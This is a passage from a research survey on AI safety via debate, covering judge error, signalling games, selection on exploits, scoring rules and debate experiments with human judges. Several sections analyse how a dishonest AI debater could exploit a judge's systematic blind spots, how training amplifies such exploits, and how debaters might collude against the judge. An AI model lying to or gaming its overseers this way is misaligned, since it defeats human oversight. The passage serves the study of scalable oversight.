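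Judges can't do much better than this. If every bit of a question can affect the answer, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits of a question of length *n*, or about 20 bits when *n* is a million. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most three bits if it must still be right two thirds of the time. It would also be hard to prove that an easily computed problem needs much more, because a proof that one needs log₂ *n* + 6 bits would improve the best known lower bound on how many gates a computation needs, a central question in complexity theory.

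This measure leaves out most of the work in a debate. It does not count the effort of finding the mistake, the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the transcript can be far longer than the part the judge reads. The theorem assumes an opponent who can always refute obfuscated arguments, so it does not make them any easier to refute. It also requires the judge to follow the procedure perfectly. A person who read 23 bits, with a 1% chance of misreading each, would read all of them correctly 79% of the time.

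### Judges with blind spots

Real judges misread evidence and misjudge arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) objects that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises the flaw, and notes that even trained judges show biases such as anchoring on the first figure they hear.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes human error in its mathematical model, but the model has one AI system and no opponent. A person asks the AI about details of its claim and checks the replies, rejecting the claim if any check fails and accepting it if enough succeed. Anyone applying the model must supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person gets a check wrong.

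One example is an organiser checking whether a conference schedule has a conflict. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks 20 at random, possibly repeating some. An organiser who never makes a mistake accepts every sound schedule, but also accepts 82% of those that break one requirement. An organiser who gets each check wrong 1% of the time accepts 82% of sound schedules and 67% of those that break one requirement. More checks would catch more conflicts but reject more sound schedules. If an opponent named the broken requirement, the organiser could confirm it with a single check, which would be right 99% of the time.

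Whether repeating the debate helps depends on the judge's mistakes being random. Suppose the judge in the first example always mistakes an 8 for a 9. The liar who says 37 can lead the debate to the last number and win. If the first debater truthfully says 36, a dishonest opponent can also win by leading the judge to that number. Repeating the debate doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistake every time.

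According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They also suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk. In their paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that what matters is whether a debater can reach a claim that the judge gets wrong, not the judge's average accuracy.

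A judge's accuracy on randomly chosen claims can be much higher than its accuracy on claims chosen by a liar. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of small claims and always wrong about the other 1%. A liar who knows the judge's weaknesses and can end the debate on any of 200 unrelated claims has an 87% chance of finding at least one that the judge gets wrong. Recursive debate is powerful because debaters can divide up an argument in many ways, but this also gives a liar more chances to find an error to exploit.

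If a jury of five replaces the judge, each juror is wrong about a different random 1% of claims, and the majority decides, at least three jurors will be wrong together on only about one claim in 100,000. A liar with 200 claims to choose from would find one that the majority gets wrong about 0.2% of the time. If all five jurors are wrong about the same claims, the liar's chance is still 87%, and adding more jurors like them doesn't lower it. Voudouris and colleagues also predict that majority voting preserves an error that most of the jury shares.

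AI judges currently tend to make the same errors, so adding more of them to a jury helps little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors when several copies of a model voted on LLMBar, a test of how well AI judges compare responses. For the Qwen3 models, it was between 0.94 and 0.97. At 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent ones. For the MiniMax models, it was about 0.7, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.3. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time when judging whether an answer was correct, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

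## Models of learning and evolution that ask which equilibrium is reached

An equilibrium in which senders are honest can exist without any population ever reaching it, because equilibrium means only that no individual would gain by being the only one to change strategy. Animals and AI models start with other behaviour and change step by step, and they may reach a different equilibrium or none. In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman (2013) use signalling as their main example to argue that biologists have often confused why a behaviour is stable with how it arose.

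### Strategies that grow when they succeed

The simplest model of the process is replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. If strategy *i* has a share *x*ᵢ and an average payoff *π*ᵢ, and the population's average payoff is *π̄*, the share changes at the rate *x*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ − *π̄*). Suppose 10% of senders lie, and liars have three offspring each while honest senders have two. Liars then make up 14.3% of the next generation and 20% of the one after that. In practice, the liars' payoff would change as they became more common. The starting mixes of strategies that lead to a given outcome make up its basin of attraction.

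Honest communication can fail to evolve even when nobody has a reason to lie. In a game devised by the philosopher David Lewis, a sender sees which of two states holds and sends one of two signals, and both players gain if the receiver picks the act that suits the state. Huttegger and Zollman report that nearly every starting population ends up communicating perfectly if the states are equally likely, but that this is far from guaranteed if one state is nine times as likely as the other. A receiver who ignores the signals and always picks the act that suits the common state is right 90% of the time. While most signals are still uninformative, receivers do better by ignoring them, and senders then gain nothing by making them informative.

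With three equally likely states, 5% of simulated populations got stuck in a partial-communication equilibrium, where two states share a signal and the receiver is therefore right only two-thirds of the time.

### How often honest begging evolves

Parent and child also have a conflict of interest in the Sir Philip Sidney game. If begging lowers a child's chance of survival enough to deter healthy children, the honest equilibrium is the only one in which each player would do strictly worse by switching strategy. Biologists took this as a reason to expect honesty. But the game also has a pooling equilibrium, in which no child begs and parents ignore begging. Huttegger and Zollman found that populations were more likely to evolve to pooling than to honest signalling, and in some cases fewer than 20% of random starting populations became honest.

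The numbers used earlier for this game suggest why. A needy child gains 0.65 if begging persuades a parent to feed it, after allowing for the parent's loss. If begging sets the child back 0.3, the child benefits overall only when at least 46% of parents feed children that beg and no others. If begging sets it back 0.6, that figure is 92%. Either setback can sustain honesty once it exists, but the larger one makes it much harder for begging to spread.

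To test how general the problem is, Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of the game, each with an honest equilibrium, and started each version from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the versions, hardly any populations became honest. Honesty was more likely to evolve when the signal's cost was close to the minimum needed to deter liars.

They ran a similar test on games where the penalty for begging was too small for full honesty, and found that hybrid equilibria, in which some healthy children beg and parents feed only some beggars, evolved much more often. They then let children choose between a signal with a large penalty and one with a small penalty, which made both kinds of equilibrium possible in the same game. The hybrid was more likely in the vast majority of versions, except when both penalties were very small. A hybrid equilibrium based on a signal with almost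 no penalty is hard to tell apart from pooling and rarely evolves.

These simulations used one kind of dynamics without mutation, and their random parameters may not resemble those in nature. But the result isn't limited to begging. Wagner (2013), in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, found that separating equilibria were also unlikely to emerge in Spence's model of education, both under replicator dynamics and when players switched to the best response to current behaviour.

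### Cycles and small populations

A population can also keep changing without settling on any equilibrium. In the earlier example of a judge of arguments, 40% of senders have a true claim, and liars lose 0.3 by mimicking a truthful sender's detailed argument. Suppose there are many judges, and the policies of successful ones spread. At the start, 10% of liars mimic and half the judges accept detailed arguments. Mimicry gives a liar an average net payoff of 0.2, and accepting gives a judge an average of 0.62 per sender, so both become more common. Once more than four ninths of liars mimic, judges lose on average by accepting, so fewer accept. When fewer than 30% of judges accept, liars lose on average by mimicking, so mimicry declines too, and eventually more judges accept again.

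Under replicator dynamics, this cycle repeats forever. Averaged over a full cycle, four ninths of liars mimic and 30% of judges accept, as in the hybrid equilibrium. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) explains that a small amount of mutation turns the cycle into a spiral that converges to a point near the hybrid equilibrium. Such a population could therefore plausibly end up partially honest.

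They also describe games where the sender's and receiver's interests are completely opposed. No equilibrium of these games allows communication, but the population may never reach an equilibrium. Its strategies can instead keep changing chaotically, and while they do, the signals carry some information about the state.

Small populations can signal more honestly than they would at any equilibrium. In one game that Huttegger and colleagues discuss, signalling does not reduce the sender's payoff, and the receiver wants to accept only in the "high" state, which occurs 40% of the time. The sender gets 1 whenever the receiver accepts, 0.8 for a correct rejection and 0 for a mistaken one. The game has only pooling equilibria, in which the receiver always rejects. In a small population with rare mutations, individuals signalled perfectly 57% of the time, and the population was at an equilibrium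 only 19% of the time.

Moving from pooling to honest signalling raises the sender's average payoff from 0.48 to 0.88 and the receiver's from 0.6 to 1. Lying would then raise the sender's payoff only from 0.88 to 1, so populations become honest more readily than they stop being honest. The effect fades as the population grows. It also depends on each individual playing both roles, so that honest lineages benefit from good communication as receivers too. In debate training, a debater usually gains nothing from the judge being right.

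### Individual learners

Learning by one sender and one receiver can have similar results. Huttegger and colleagues apply the urn model described earlier to both players. In Lewis's game with two equally likely states, the players are certain to reach perfect communication eventually. With more states, they may end up using two signals for one state and a single signal for two others.

In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had pairs of reinforcement learners play the Sidney game for 500 rounds, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. With the most effective learning settings, the learner in the child's role most often learned never to signal, doing so in 46% to 83% of runs depending on the payoffs. The parent learned either to give the food regardless of the signal or to keep it. They conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling. However,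 the child was either always in need or never in need, so a signal could not convey any information about need. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether such learners would become honest when need varies.

### When the judge does not adapt

In most of these models, both senders and receivers adapt. *Communication and Common Interest* points out that receivers have no reason to listen if lying is common, and senders have no reason to talk if nobody listens. Falling trust therefore limits how far mimicry can spread.

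In AI training, the judge is often a model that stays fixed while the debater learns. Suppose the judge in the example above always accepts 90% of detailed arguments, perhaps because it was trained when few liars could produce them. A liar then gains a net 0.6 by mimicking, however many others do the same, so all liars come to mimic. Only 40% of the arguments are then true, but the judge still accepts 90% of them and loses an average of 0.9 per sender. A judge that adapted would start rejecting them.

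A fixed judge can also do better than one that adapts. If it accepts only 25% of detailed arguments, a liar loses 0.05 by mimicking them, so liars stop. Truthful senders continue as long as making the argument reduces their payoff by less than 0.25. Every detailed argument is then true, and the judge gains 0.2 per sender instead of the zero it expects in the hybrid equilibrium. An adapting judge would respond to a run of true arguments by accepting more of them, and mimicry would return.

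But the right level of suspicion depends on the cost of mimicry, which training can lower. If that cost falls from 0.3 to 0.2, all liars mimic again, and the judge that accepts 25% of arguments loses 0.25 per sender.

Developers could retrain the judge on recent arguments, but they would need to know which ones were right and retrain often enough. Huttegger and colleagues describe a version of Lewis's game, with states that are not equally likely, where the speed of experimentation matters even though the players' interests coincide. As Skyrms explains, any uniform mutation reduces the many pooling equilibria to a single point. If receivers try new strategies at least as often as senders do, almost every population moves away from that point and learns to communicate. If receivers experiment much less than senders, some populations get stuck there, with nearly all receivers guessing the common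 state.

If the judge is fixed, an opponent who learns alongside the debater can do some of the adapting instead. When a new trick starts to win, the opponent gets more reward by learning to expose it. This works only if the judge can recognise that the trick has been exposed.

### What selection does to a rare exploit

In the earlier example of best-of-*n* selection, 1% of a model's arguments exploited an error in the judge, and the judge scored these above all others. The chance that an exploit wins is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If a critic exposes some exploits before the judge scores the arguments, the exposed ones drop to the bottom of the ranking.

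| Arguments drawn (*n*) | No critic | Critic exposes 90% of exploits | Critic exposes 99% of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

A critic that exposes 90% of exploits therefore offsets a tenfold increase in the number of arguments drawn. If the developer draws 100 arguments instead of one, the critic has to expose 99% of exploits to keep the risk at 1%.

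Training can compound the effect. Suppose a developer draws arguments from a model four at a time, keeps the winner of each group, and trains the model on the winners. If the model reproduces the winners' mix of arguments exactly, exploits grow from 1% of its output to 4% after one round, 15% after two, 47% after three and 92% after four. Four rounds of choosing among four arguments have the same effect as choosing once among 256.

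A critic that misses a random 10% of exploits reverses this trend. An exploit then has only about a 0.4% chance of winning the first round, so exploits become rarer each round. In general, a rare exploit spreads if *n* times the fraction the critic misses exceeds 1. With *n* = 4 draws, the critic has to expose more than three quarters of exploits to stop them from spreading.

But suppose the critic always misses the same kind of exploit, which makes up a tenth of all exploits. That kind starts at 0.1% of the model's output and reaches 23% after four rounds and 64% after five. The critic's average success rate is the same in both cases, but when its misses are systematic, training makes the missed exploits more common.

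### A judge who trusts the equilibrium

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, has argued that a judge who trusts debate can stop it from working. Recall the judge who can add two numbers but not eight. Suppose training has succeeded, so the first debater always gives the right total, and the judge knows this. If the second debater disagrees, the judge will assume it is lying. Even clear proof that the first debater made a false statement may not change the verdict, because the mistake might not affect the total. Since the second debater then gains nothing by finding errors, the first is no longer penalised for making them, and the incentive that kept it honest is gone.

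A distrustful judge causes a different problem early in training. Both debaters often make false claims at that stage, so the judge has no reason to believe a claim about half of the list just because nobody has refuted it. A debater who learns to divide the sum into smaller sums wins no more often than before, and debaters may never develop the method that debate relies on.

Paul Christiano's answer was to give the judge a rule. If nobody challenges a statement while there is still time to debate it, the judge assumes that the debater could have defended it. If someone challenges it, the debaters hold a shorter debate about that statement, and the judge decides the whole contest on the result. A debater who makes a false step then loses, whatever the judge thinks of the debater's record. The rule is a commitment, like the one made by the judge who accepts only 25% of arguments. Christiano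 acknowledged that the assumption about unchallenged statements would be wrong at the start of training, and that how much a judge can infer from them later is an open research question.

### Rewards for conceding

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposes scoring each statement separately so that a judge can give an honest opinion throughout training. One debater makes a proposal, and the two then take turns to object or concede. The judge assesses each objection as if nobody will answer it. If an objection is convincing, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the other loses 2. A debater who concedes gains nothing.

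In his example, someone asks what to do with $100. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The second AI concedes. Each has gained 1 point and lost 2.

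The uneven scores are meant to make conceding better than lying. Suppose opponents successfully answer 95% of false objections. If each successful objection moved 1 point from one debater to the other, a false objection would gain 1 point and then lose 0.95 on average, which is slightly better than conceding. Training would therefore favour debaters who are honest until they are losing and then lie. With a 2-point penalty, a false objection scores −0.9 on average, and conceding is better whenever the opponent answers more than half of false objections.

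The proposal assumes that every bad argument has a convincing refutation, and that bad refutations can themselves be refuted. It would also let developers penalise any lying they detected inside the models, since neither debater would be meant to lie. But honest debaters would concede almost immediately, so the models would get little practice at the later stages of a debate.

In the comments, Rohin Shah objected that the penalty could also deter honest debaters from objecting. Suppose a debater has spotted a lie, but a false reply to their objection would convince the judge 60% of the time. If the debater looks one reply ahead, objecting has an expected score of 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, so they concede and the lie goes unchallenged. With a 1-point penalty, the expected score would be 0.4 and the debater would object. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem, because false replies would have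 to fail more than half the time in every case.

Another commenter warned that the debaters might collude, since each successful objection lowers their combined score by 1 and they would do better together by staying silent. Demski replied that debaters trained to maximise the score of each statement separately would not learn to cooperate this way.

Shah also argued that zero-sum scoring can support honesty without any of this. If honest arguments soon reach a point that nobody can convincingly dispute, the honest debater gets the last word and wins. But if every statement, true or false, has an apparent refutation, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium, because the rewards don't distinguish true statements from false ones. Shah expected either that the first debater would say anything and the second would concede, or that the two would object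 to each other until one happened to have the last word.

Demski accepted this and made an argument about training instead. Convincing false refutations might exist for every statement but be harder to find than honest ones. A model that had already learned to be honest might then stay honest, because small steps towards lying would produce unconvincing lies that lose, and it could not learn to lie well in a single step. He thought it would be hard to become confident in this argument's assumptions. He also conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring rule, since if false objections are hard to find, a losing debater cannot keep producing them anyway.

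This defence also weakens as optimisation increases, because a debater who makes enough attempts will find even a rare false refutation that convinces the judge.

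## Evidence from animal signals and from laboratory games with people

Biologists can observe signals that natural selection has shaped over many generations, in contests where a wrong judgement can lead to injury or death. But animals do not make arguments, and nobody can rerun their evolution with different payoffs. In laboratory games with people, an experimenter can change one payoff and observe the effect, although the messages are usually numbers or symbols and the players may have only an hour or so to learn.

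### False badges on paper wasps

Queens of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* compete for rank, and the black spots on their faces indicate how well they fight. Wasps with more broken and wavy spots tend to be more dominant. Growing the spots doesn't clearly take much energy or other resources, so one might expect weak wasps to evolve the faces of strong ones.

In *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, Tibbetts and Dale (2004) painted false facial markings on some wasps and found that rivals attacked them considerably more than wasps whose paint left their markings unchanged. Milius reports in *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* that fights with a repainted wasp lasted unusually long.

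This leaves open how a rival can tell that a face is false. In *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, Tibbetts and Izzo (2010) changed faces and behaviour separately. They painted some queens to look like the top quarter of fighters, gave others a hormone-like chemical that makes wasps behave more dominantly, gave a third group both treatments and a fourth neither. Each queen then spent two hours with an unfamiliar rival of similar size. Over 81 contests, only the queens that looked stronger but behaved as usual received extra aggression. Queens given both treatments fared no worse than untreated ones. When queens were given only the chemical, their contests more often ended without either wasp submitting.

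Tibbetts and Izzo suggest that the punishment is a by-product of self-interest. If a rival looks strong but acts weak, a wasp that keeps fighting may win a higher rank than one that backs down because of the rival's face. Wasps can therefore enforce honesty without making a sacrifice, just as a debater exposes an opponent's lies in order to win.

However, the wasps responded to a mismatch, which a consistent exaggeration might not produce. The queens with both treatments don't show how wasps respond to a consistent exaggeration, because the chemical may have made these queens as formidable as they looked. In earlier trials, treated queens dominated their rivals 70% of the time. A judge who looks only for contradictions could similarly miss a false account that is consistent.

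Wasps also don't test every rival. In brief encounters over something of little value, they judge a rival by its face, whether or not the face is accurate, and they test each other when the contest is longer or the prize is larger. Suppose a wasp with a false face gains 1 point each time a rival accepts it and loses 5 points each time a rival tests it. The false face then benefits her on average if rivals test it less than one time in six.

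The badge may not work everywhere. Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues (2011) note in *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* that a large fraction of queens in Spanish and Italian populations have identical yellow faces with no spots. Rivals can't learn much about those queens from their faces, as in a pooling equilibrium.

### Crabs and mantis shrimps that bluff

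A male fiddler crab has one enormous claw, which he uses to threaten and fight other males over burrows. If he loses it, he grows a replacement of similar size that is lighter and more slender. Patricia Backwell and colleagues reported in 2000 that these weaker claws still deter rivals, and later work found that males cannot tell the two kinds apart.

Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, measured the bluff in a crab species from northern Australia. Regrown claws closed with less force than original ones. Among crabs of the same body size, a larger original claw meant a stronger grip, but a larger regrown claw did not. The researchers also took males from their burrows, released them nearby and recorded each male's first fight with a resident.

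| Resident's claw | Intruder's claw | Fights | Resident won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 98 | 94% |
| Original | Regrown | 44 | 86% |
| Regrown | Original | 34 | 71% |

Residents with a weak claw lost more often, but intruders with one did not. An intruder can walk away from a resident that looks dangerous, but a resident has to face any intruder that arrives or give up its burrow.

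Bluffers made up about 7% of this population, according to the British Ecological Society's *Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals*. In the species that Backwell and colleagues studied in 2000, the share was as high as 44%. Even at 44%, backing away from large claws can make sense. If a crab gains 1 point by fighting a bluffer and loses 3 by fighting a strong rival, it should back away unless more than three quarters of large claws belong to bluffers.

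The number of crabs that can bluff is limited because a crab gets a weak claw only after losing a strong one. Debate training has no similar limit on lies, and any lie that wins becomes more common.

Mantis shrimps bluff for a short time after moulting. Their new shell is too soft to fight safely, but they still spread their front limbs in the threat display that normally precedes a blow. Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell described this behaviour in 1983. Eldridge Adams later watched hundreds of confrontations between the animals, and a University of Rochester account quotes him as concluding that theory gives no reason to expect their communication to always be reliable.

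In a 1995 model by Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons, the strongest and weakest animals threaten, while those in between do not. The weakest would lose a fight, so they have the most to gain from preventing one. A debater assigned a false answer is in much the same position if it earns the same reward for conceding as for being exposed.

### Snakes that copy a venomous species

The harmless scarlet kingsnake has almost the same red, yellow and black rings as the venomous eastern coral snake. Biologists call this resemblance Batesian mimicry, after the naturalist Henry Bates, who proposed in 1862 that harmless species gain protection by resembling dangerous ones. If he was right, the rings should not protect kingsnakes where there are no coral snakes.

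David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig tested this with more than a thousand plasticine snakes, according to the University of North Carolina magazine Endeavors. At each site, they put out a ringed snake, a snake with the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and a plain brown one. After a month they counted the attacks, and the person scoring them did not know where each replica had been. If predators ignored the pattern, a third of the attacks would be on ringed snakes.

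In Arizona, where a different species of kingsnake mimics a different species of coral snake, the ringed replicas received about 13% of attacks inside the coral snake's range and about 50% outside it. In North Carolina, they received 65% of attacks outside the range. The rings therefore increased attacks where predators had no reason to fear them, presumably because they made the snake easier to see. Some of the Arizona sites with different results were only about three miles apart, at different heights on the same mountains.

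A mimic has to resemble a dangerous species more closely where that species is rare. Harper and Pfennig (2007), in *Mimicry on the edge*, placed 300 snake replicas in North Carolina, where coral snakes are rare, and 300 in Florida, where they are common. A third were close copies of a coral snake, a third were rough copies and a third were plain brown. In North Carolina, close copies received an average of 12.5% of attacks and rough copies 41%. In Florida, the two received equal shares, but predators attacked only nine replicas there, too few for a meaningful comparison. Real kingsnakes, which mimic coral snakes, provide better evidence. Those from North Carolina closely matched the local coral snakes' proportions of red and black, while those from Florida did not.

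Harper and Pfennig's explanation is that a predator surrounded by coral snakes should avoid anything that looks remotely like one, while a predator that seldom meets them should avoid only close matches. More discriminating predators therefore favoured better mimics rather than ending mimicry. A more discerning judge might likewise eliminate a debater's crude lies and leave those that are hardest to recognise.

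Mimicry can improve even after the species being copied has disappeared from an area. Coral snakes disappeared from the Carolina Sandhills in the 1960s, according to Scientific American's *Snakes Mimic Extinct Species*. PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It's Venomous* reports that the kingsnakes there have since come to resemble coral snakes more closely. Predators may have stayed cautious long enough after the coral snakes disappeared for selection to keep refining the false signal.

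A mimic's presence also does not prove that its signal currently works. *Mimics without models* (Pfennig and Mullen, 2010) surveyed 12 cases of mimicry among North American butterflies and snakes. In ten of them, the mimic also lived in places without the dangerous species. For example, coral snakes, which the scarlet kingsnake mimics, are absent from about 60% of its range. The dangerous species may have retreated, or mimics may keep arriving from places where the pattern does protect them. The pattern may also still work in these places, because some predators migrate between the two areas or avoid bright rings instinctively. Similarly, a persuasive habit could remain common in an AI model's arguments after judges stop responding to it.

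Mimicry should also protect mimics less as they become more common, because predators then have less reason to avoid the pattern. *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (Shine, Brown and Goiran, 2022) reports an 18-year survey of harmless sea snakes near Nouméa. The snakes come in black, banded and intermediate forms. Each form gained more new members in years when it was unusually rare and fewer when it was unusually common, so none replaced the others.

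### What keeps paid senders honest

Field studies can't easily show whether honesty depends on what honest senders give up to signal or on what they would lose by lying, because the two usually vary together. Experimenters can set both directly. In *Why not lie*, pairs of blue jays played a signalling game in the laboratory. When both birds gained from the same outcome, the sender was honest however much it lost by signalling. When their interests conflicted, senders often deceived if they lost little by signalling, and much less often if they lost a lot.

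Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, separated the two costs in a game with 196 students in Budapest. The computer assigned each sender high or low quality with equal probability. The sender chose one of two symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to hand over a resource. Getting the resource was worth 1,200 forints to a sender of either quality. Giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one was worth the same amount to the receiver.

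| Extra cost of the stronger signal | Signals that matched the sender's quality | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for every sender | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low-quality senders, 200 for high-quality ones | 71% | 58% |

The experimenters also varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints to use the stronger signal, used it for free or received 100 forints. Signals matched quality 60%, 57% and 59% of the time respectively, and the differences were not significant. This strongly supports the view that honesty depends on the difference in cost between honest and dishonest senders, and that honest senders need not pay.

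In the condition with a differential cost, receivers were right only 58% of the time, though they would have been right 71% of the time if they had always followed the signal. They refused about a fifth of the senders who used the stronger signal and gave the resource to more than a third of those who used the weaker one. Even when costs make arguments more honest, a judge who doesn't know how much to rely on them will lose part of the benefit.

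### Telling the truth when a lie is free

People are often honest even when there is no penalty for lying. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang tested the cheap-talk model in which a sender wants the receiver to choose a higher number than the truth warrants. As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less information when their interests were further from the receiver's. But they conveyed more than they would in even the most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on their messages more than they would in equilibrium.

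Cai and Wang attribute much of this to limited strategic reasoning. Some senders tell the truth, others exaggerate because they assume receivers will believe them, and a few think one step further. If this is right, part of the honesty comes from inexperience, and a sender with millions of rounds of practice could lose it.

Another part comes from a dislike of lying. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). In a typical study, people roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Researchers can't identify individual liars, but they can estimate the amount of lying from the average report. Participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the payment equals the number reported, this corresponds to an average report of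 about 4.1, compared with 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone claimed a six. Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

The reluctance to lie weakens when a lie gains the sender more or harms the receiver less. In a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy, senders could earn extra money by misleading a receiver about which of two options paid the receiver more. When a successful lie gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36% lied. When the sender still gained $1 but the receiver lost $10, 17% lied. When the sender gained $10 and the receiver lost $10, 52% lied.

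These results are a poor guide to AI debaters. People have a conscience and a reputation before they enter the laboratory and after they leave. Rewarding a model for winning verdicts does nothing to preserve any reluctance to lie that it had before training, and works against that reluctance whenever lies win.

### Silence and rival senders

When senders can withhold facts but not invent them, errors often come from the receiver. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) with a game much like the earlier example of the seller with a test report. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could report it or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed it.

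Unravelling was incomplete because senders reported high numbers but often withheld low ones. Withholding helped them because receivers guessed too high after silence. Senders predicted the receivers' responses accurately on average, so they had good reason to stay silent. Receivers became more suspicious when they learned the true number after each round, but a judge on hard questions may never get such feedback.

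Competition between senders can help a receiver, because one may reveal what the other withholds, but it helps less when senders can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. In *Competition, Preference Uncertainty, and Jamming*, William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon had two senders with private biases send messages to one receiver. Both senders exaggerated more and more as the game went on, until their messages conveyed little. In Emons and Fluet's model, opposite exaggerations can cancel out, but a receiver who doesn't know how biased each sender is can't tell where the truth lies between them.

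The experiment in *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), by Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins, is the closest of these to an AI debate. Participants answered mathematics problems after hearing from two competing experts. With competition alone, less able participants did not decide as well as more able ones. The gap closed when the experimenters added a penalty for lying or a threat of verification, and having the experts exchange reasons for their answers had a similar effect. But with each of these changes, participants still did worse on difficult problems than on easy ones.

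## Debate experiments with human judges

Debate experiments usually assign one debater the right answer to a question and another the wrong one, so the rewards do little to discourage lying. If judges still tend to reach the right answer, something else must make false arguments less convincing, such as evidence that debaters cannot forge or an opponent who exposes mistakes.

### Arguments about short stories

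The first experiments used hard multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid people to write short arguments for the right answer and a wrong one, each supported by up to three extracts from the story. Judges then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could always look at the story, and in some rounds they also saw the extracts, with or without the arguments. The extracts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help further.

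Those arguments did not respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain, they were right 74.8% of the time with the extracts alone, 72.8% with the extracts and arguments, and 72.2% when counter-arguments were added. The differences were not statistically significant.

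In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used the same kind of question but hid the story from the judge. The debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, had read the story and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question them and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

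Michael and colleagues probably got a better result mainly because they hid the story from their judges, who had to rely on the debaters for everything they knew about it. Parrish and colleagues' judges could already see the story and each side's chosen extracts, so the arguments could add little.

The baselines also differ. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with showing judges the same extracts without arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared it with an adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges can do better with debate than with such an adviser even if the debaters' arguments add nothing to the quotations. An experiment that showed judges only the quotations from both sides would separate the effect of the arguments from that of the quotations.

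### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject about which people often have strong prior beliefs, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. They used 121 claims about COVID-19, with 34 judges who held mainstream views about the disease and 34 who were sceptical of those views. In debate, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and judges could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for a side chosen at random.

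| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and made sceptics more accurate.

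The consultancy sessions also give a rough measure of how much easier it is to argue for the truth. Judges who started out wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, while judges who started out right switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Although the truth had an advantage, a consultant who can persuade half of the initially correct judges to switch would still do well under training on approval.

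A judge may also be biased towards believing the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 people 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers.

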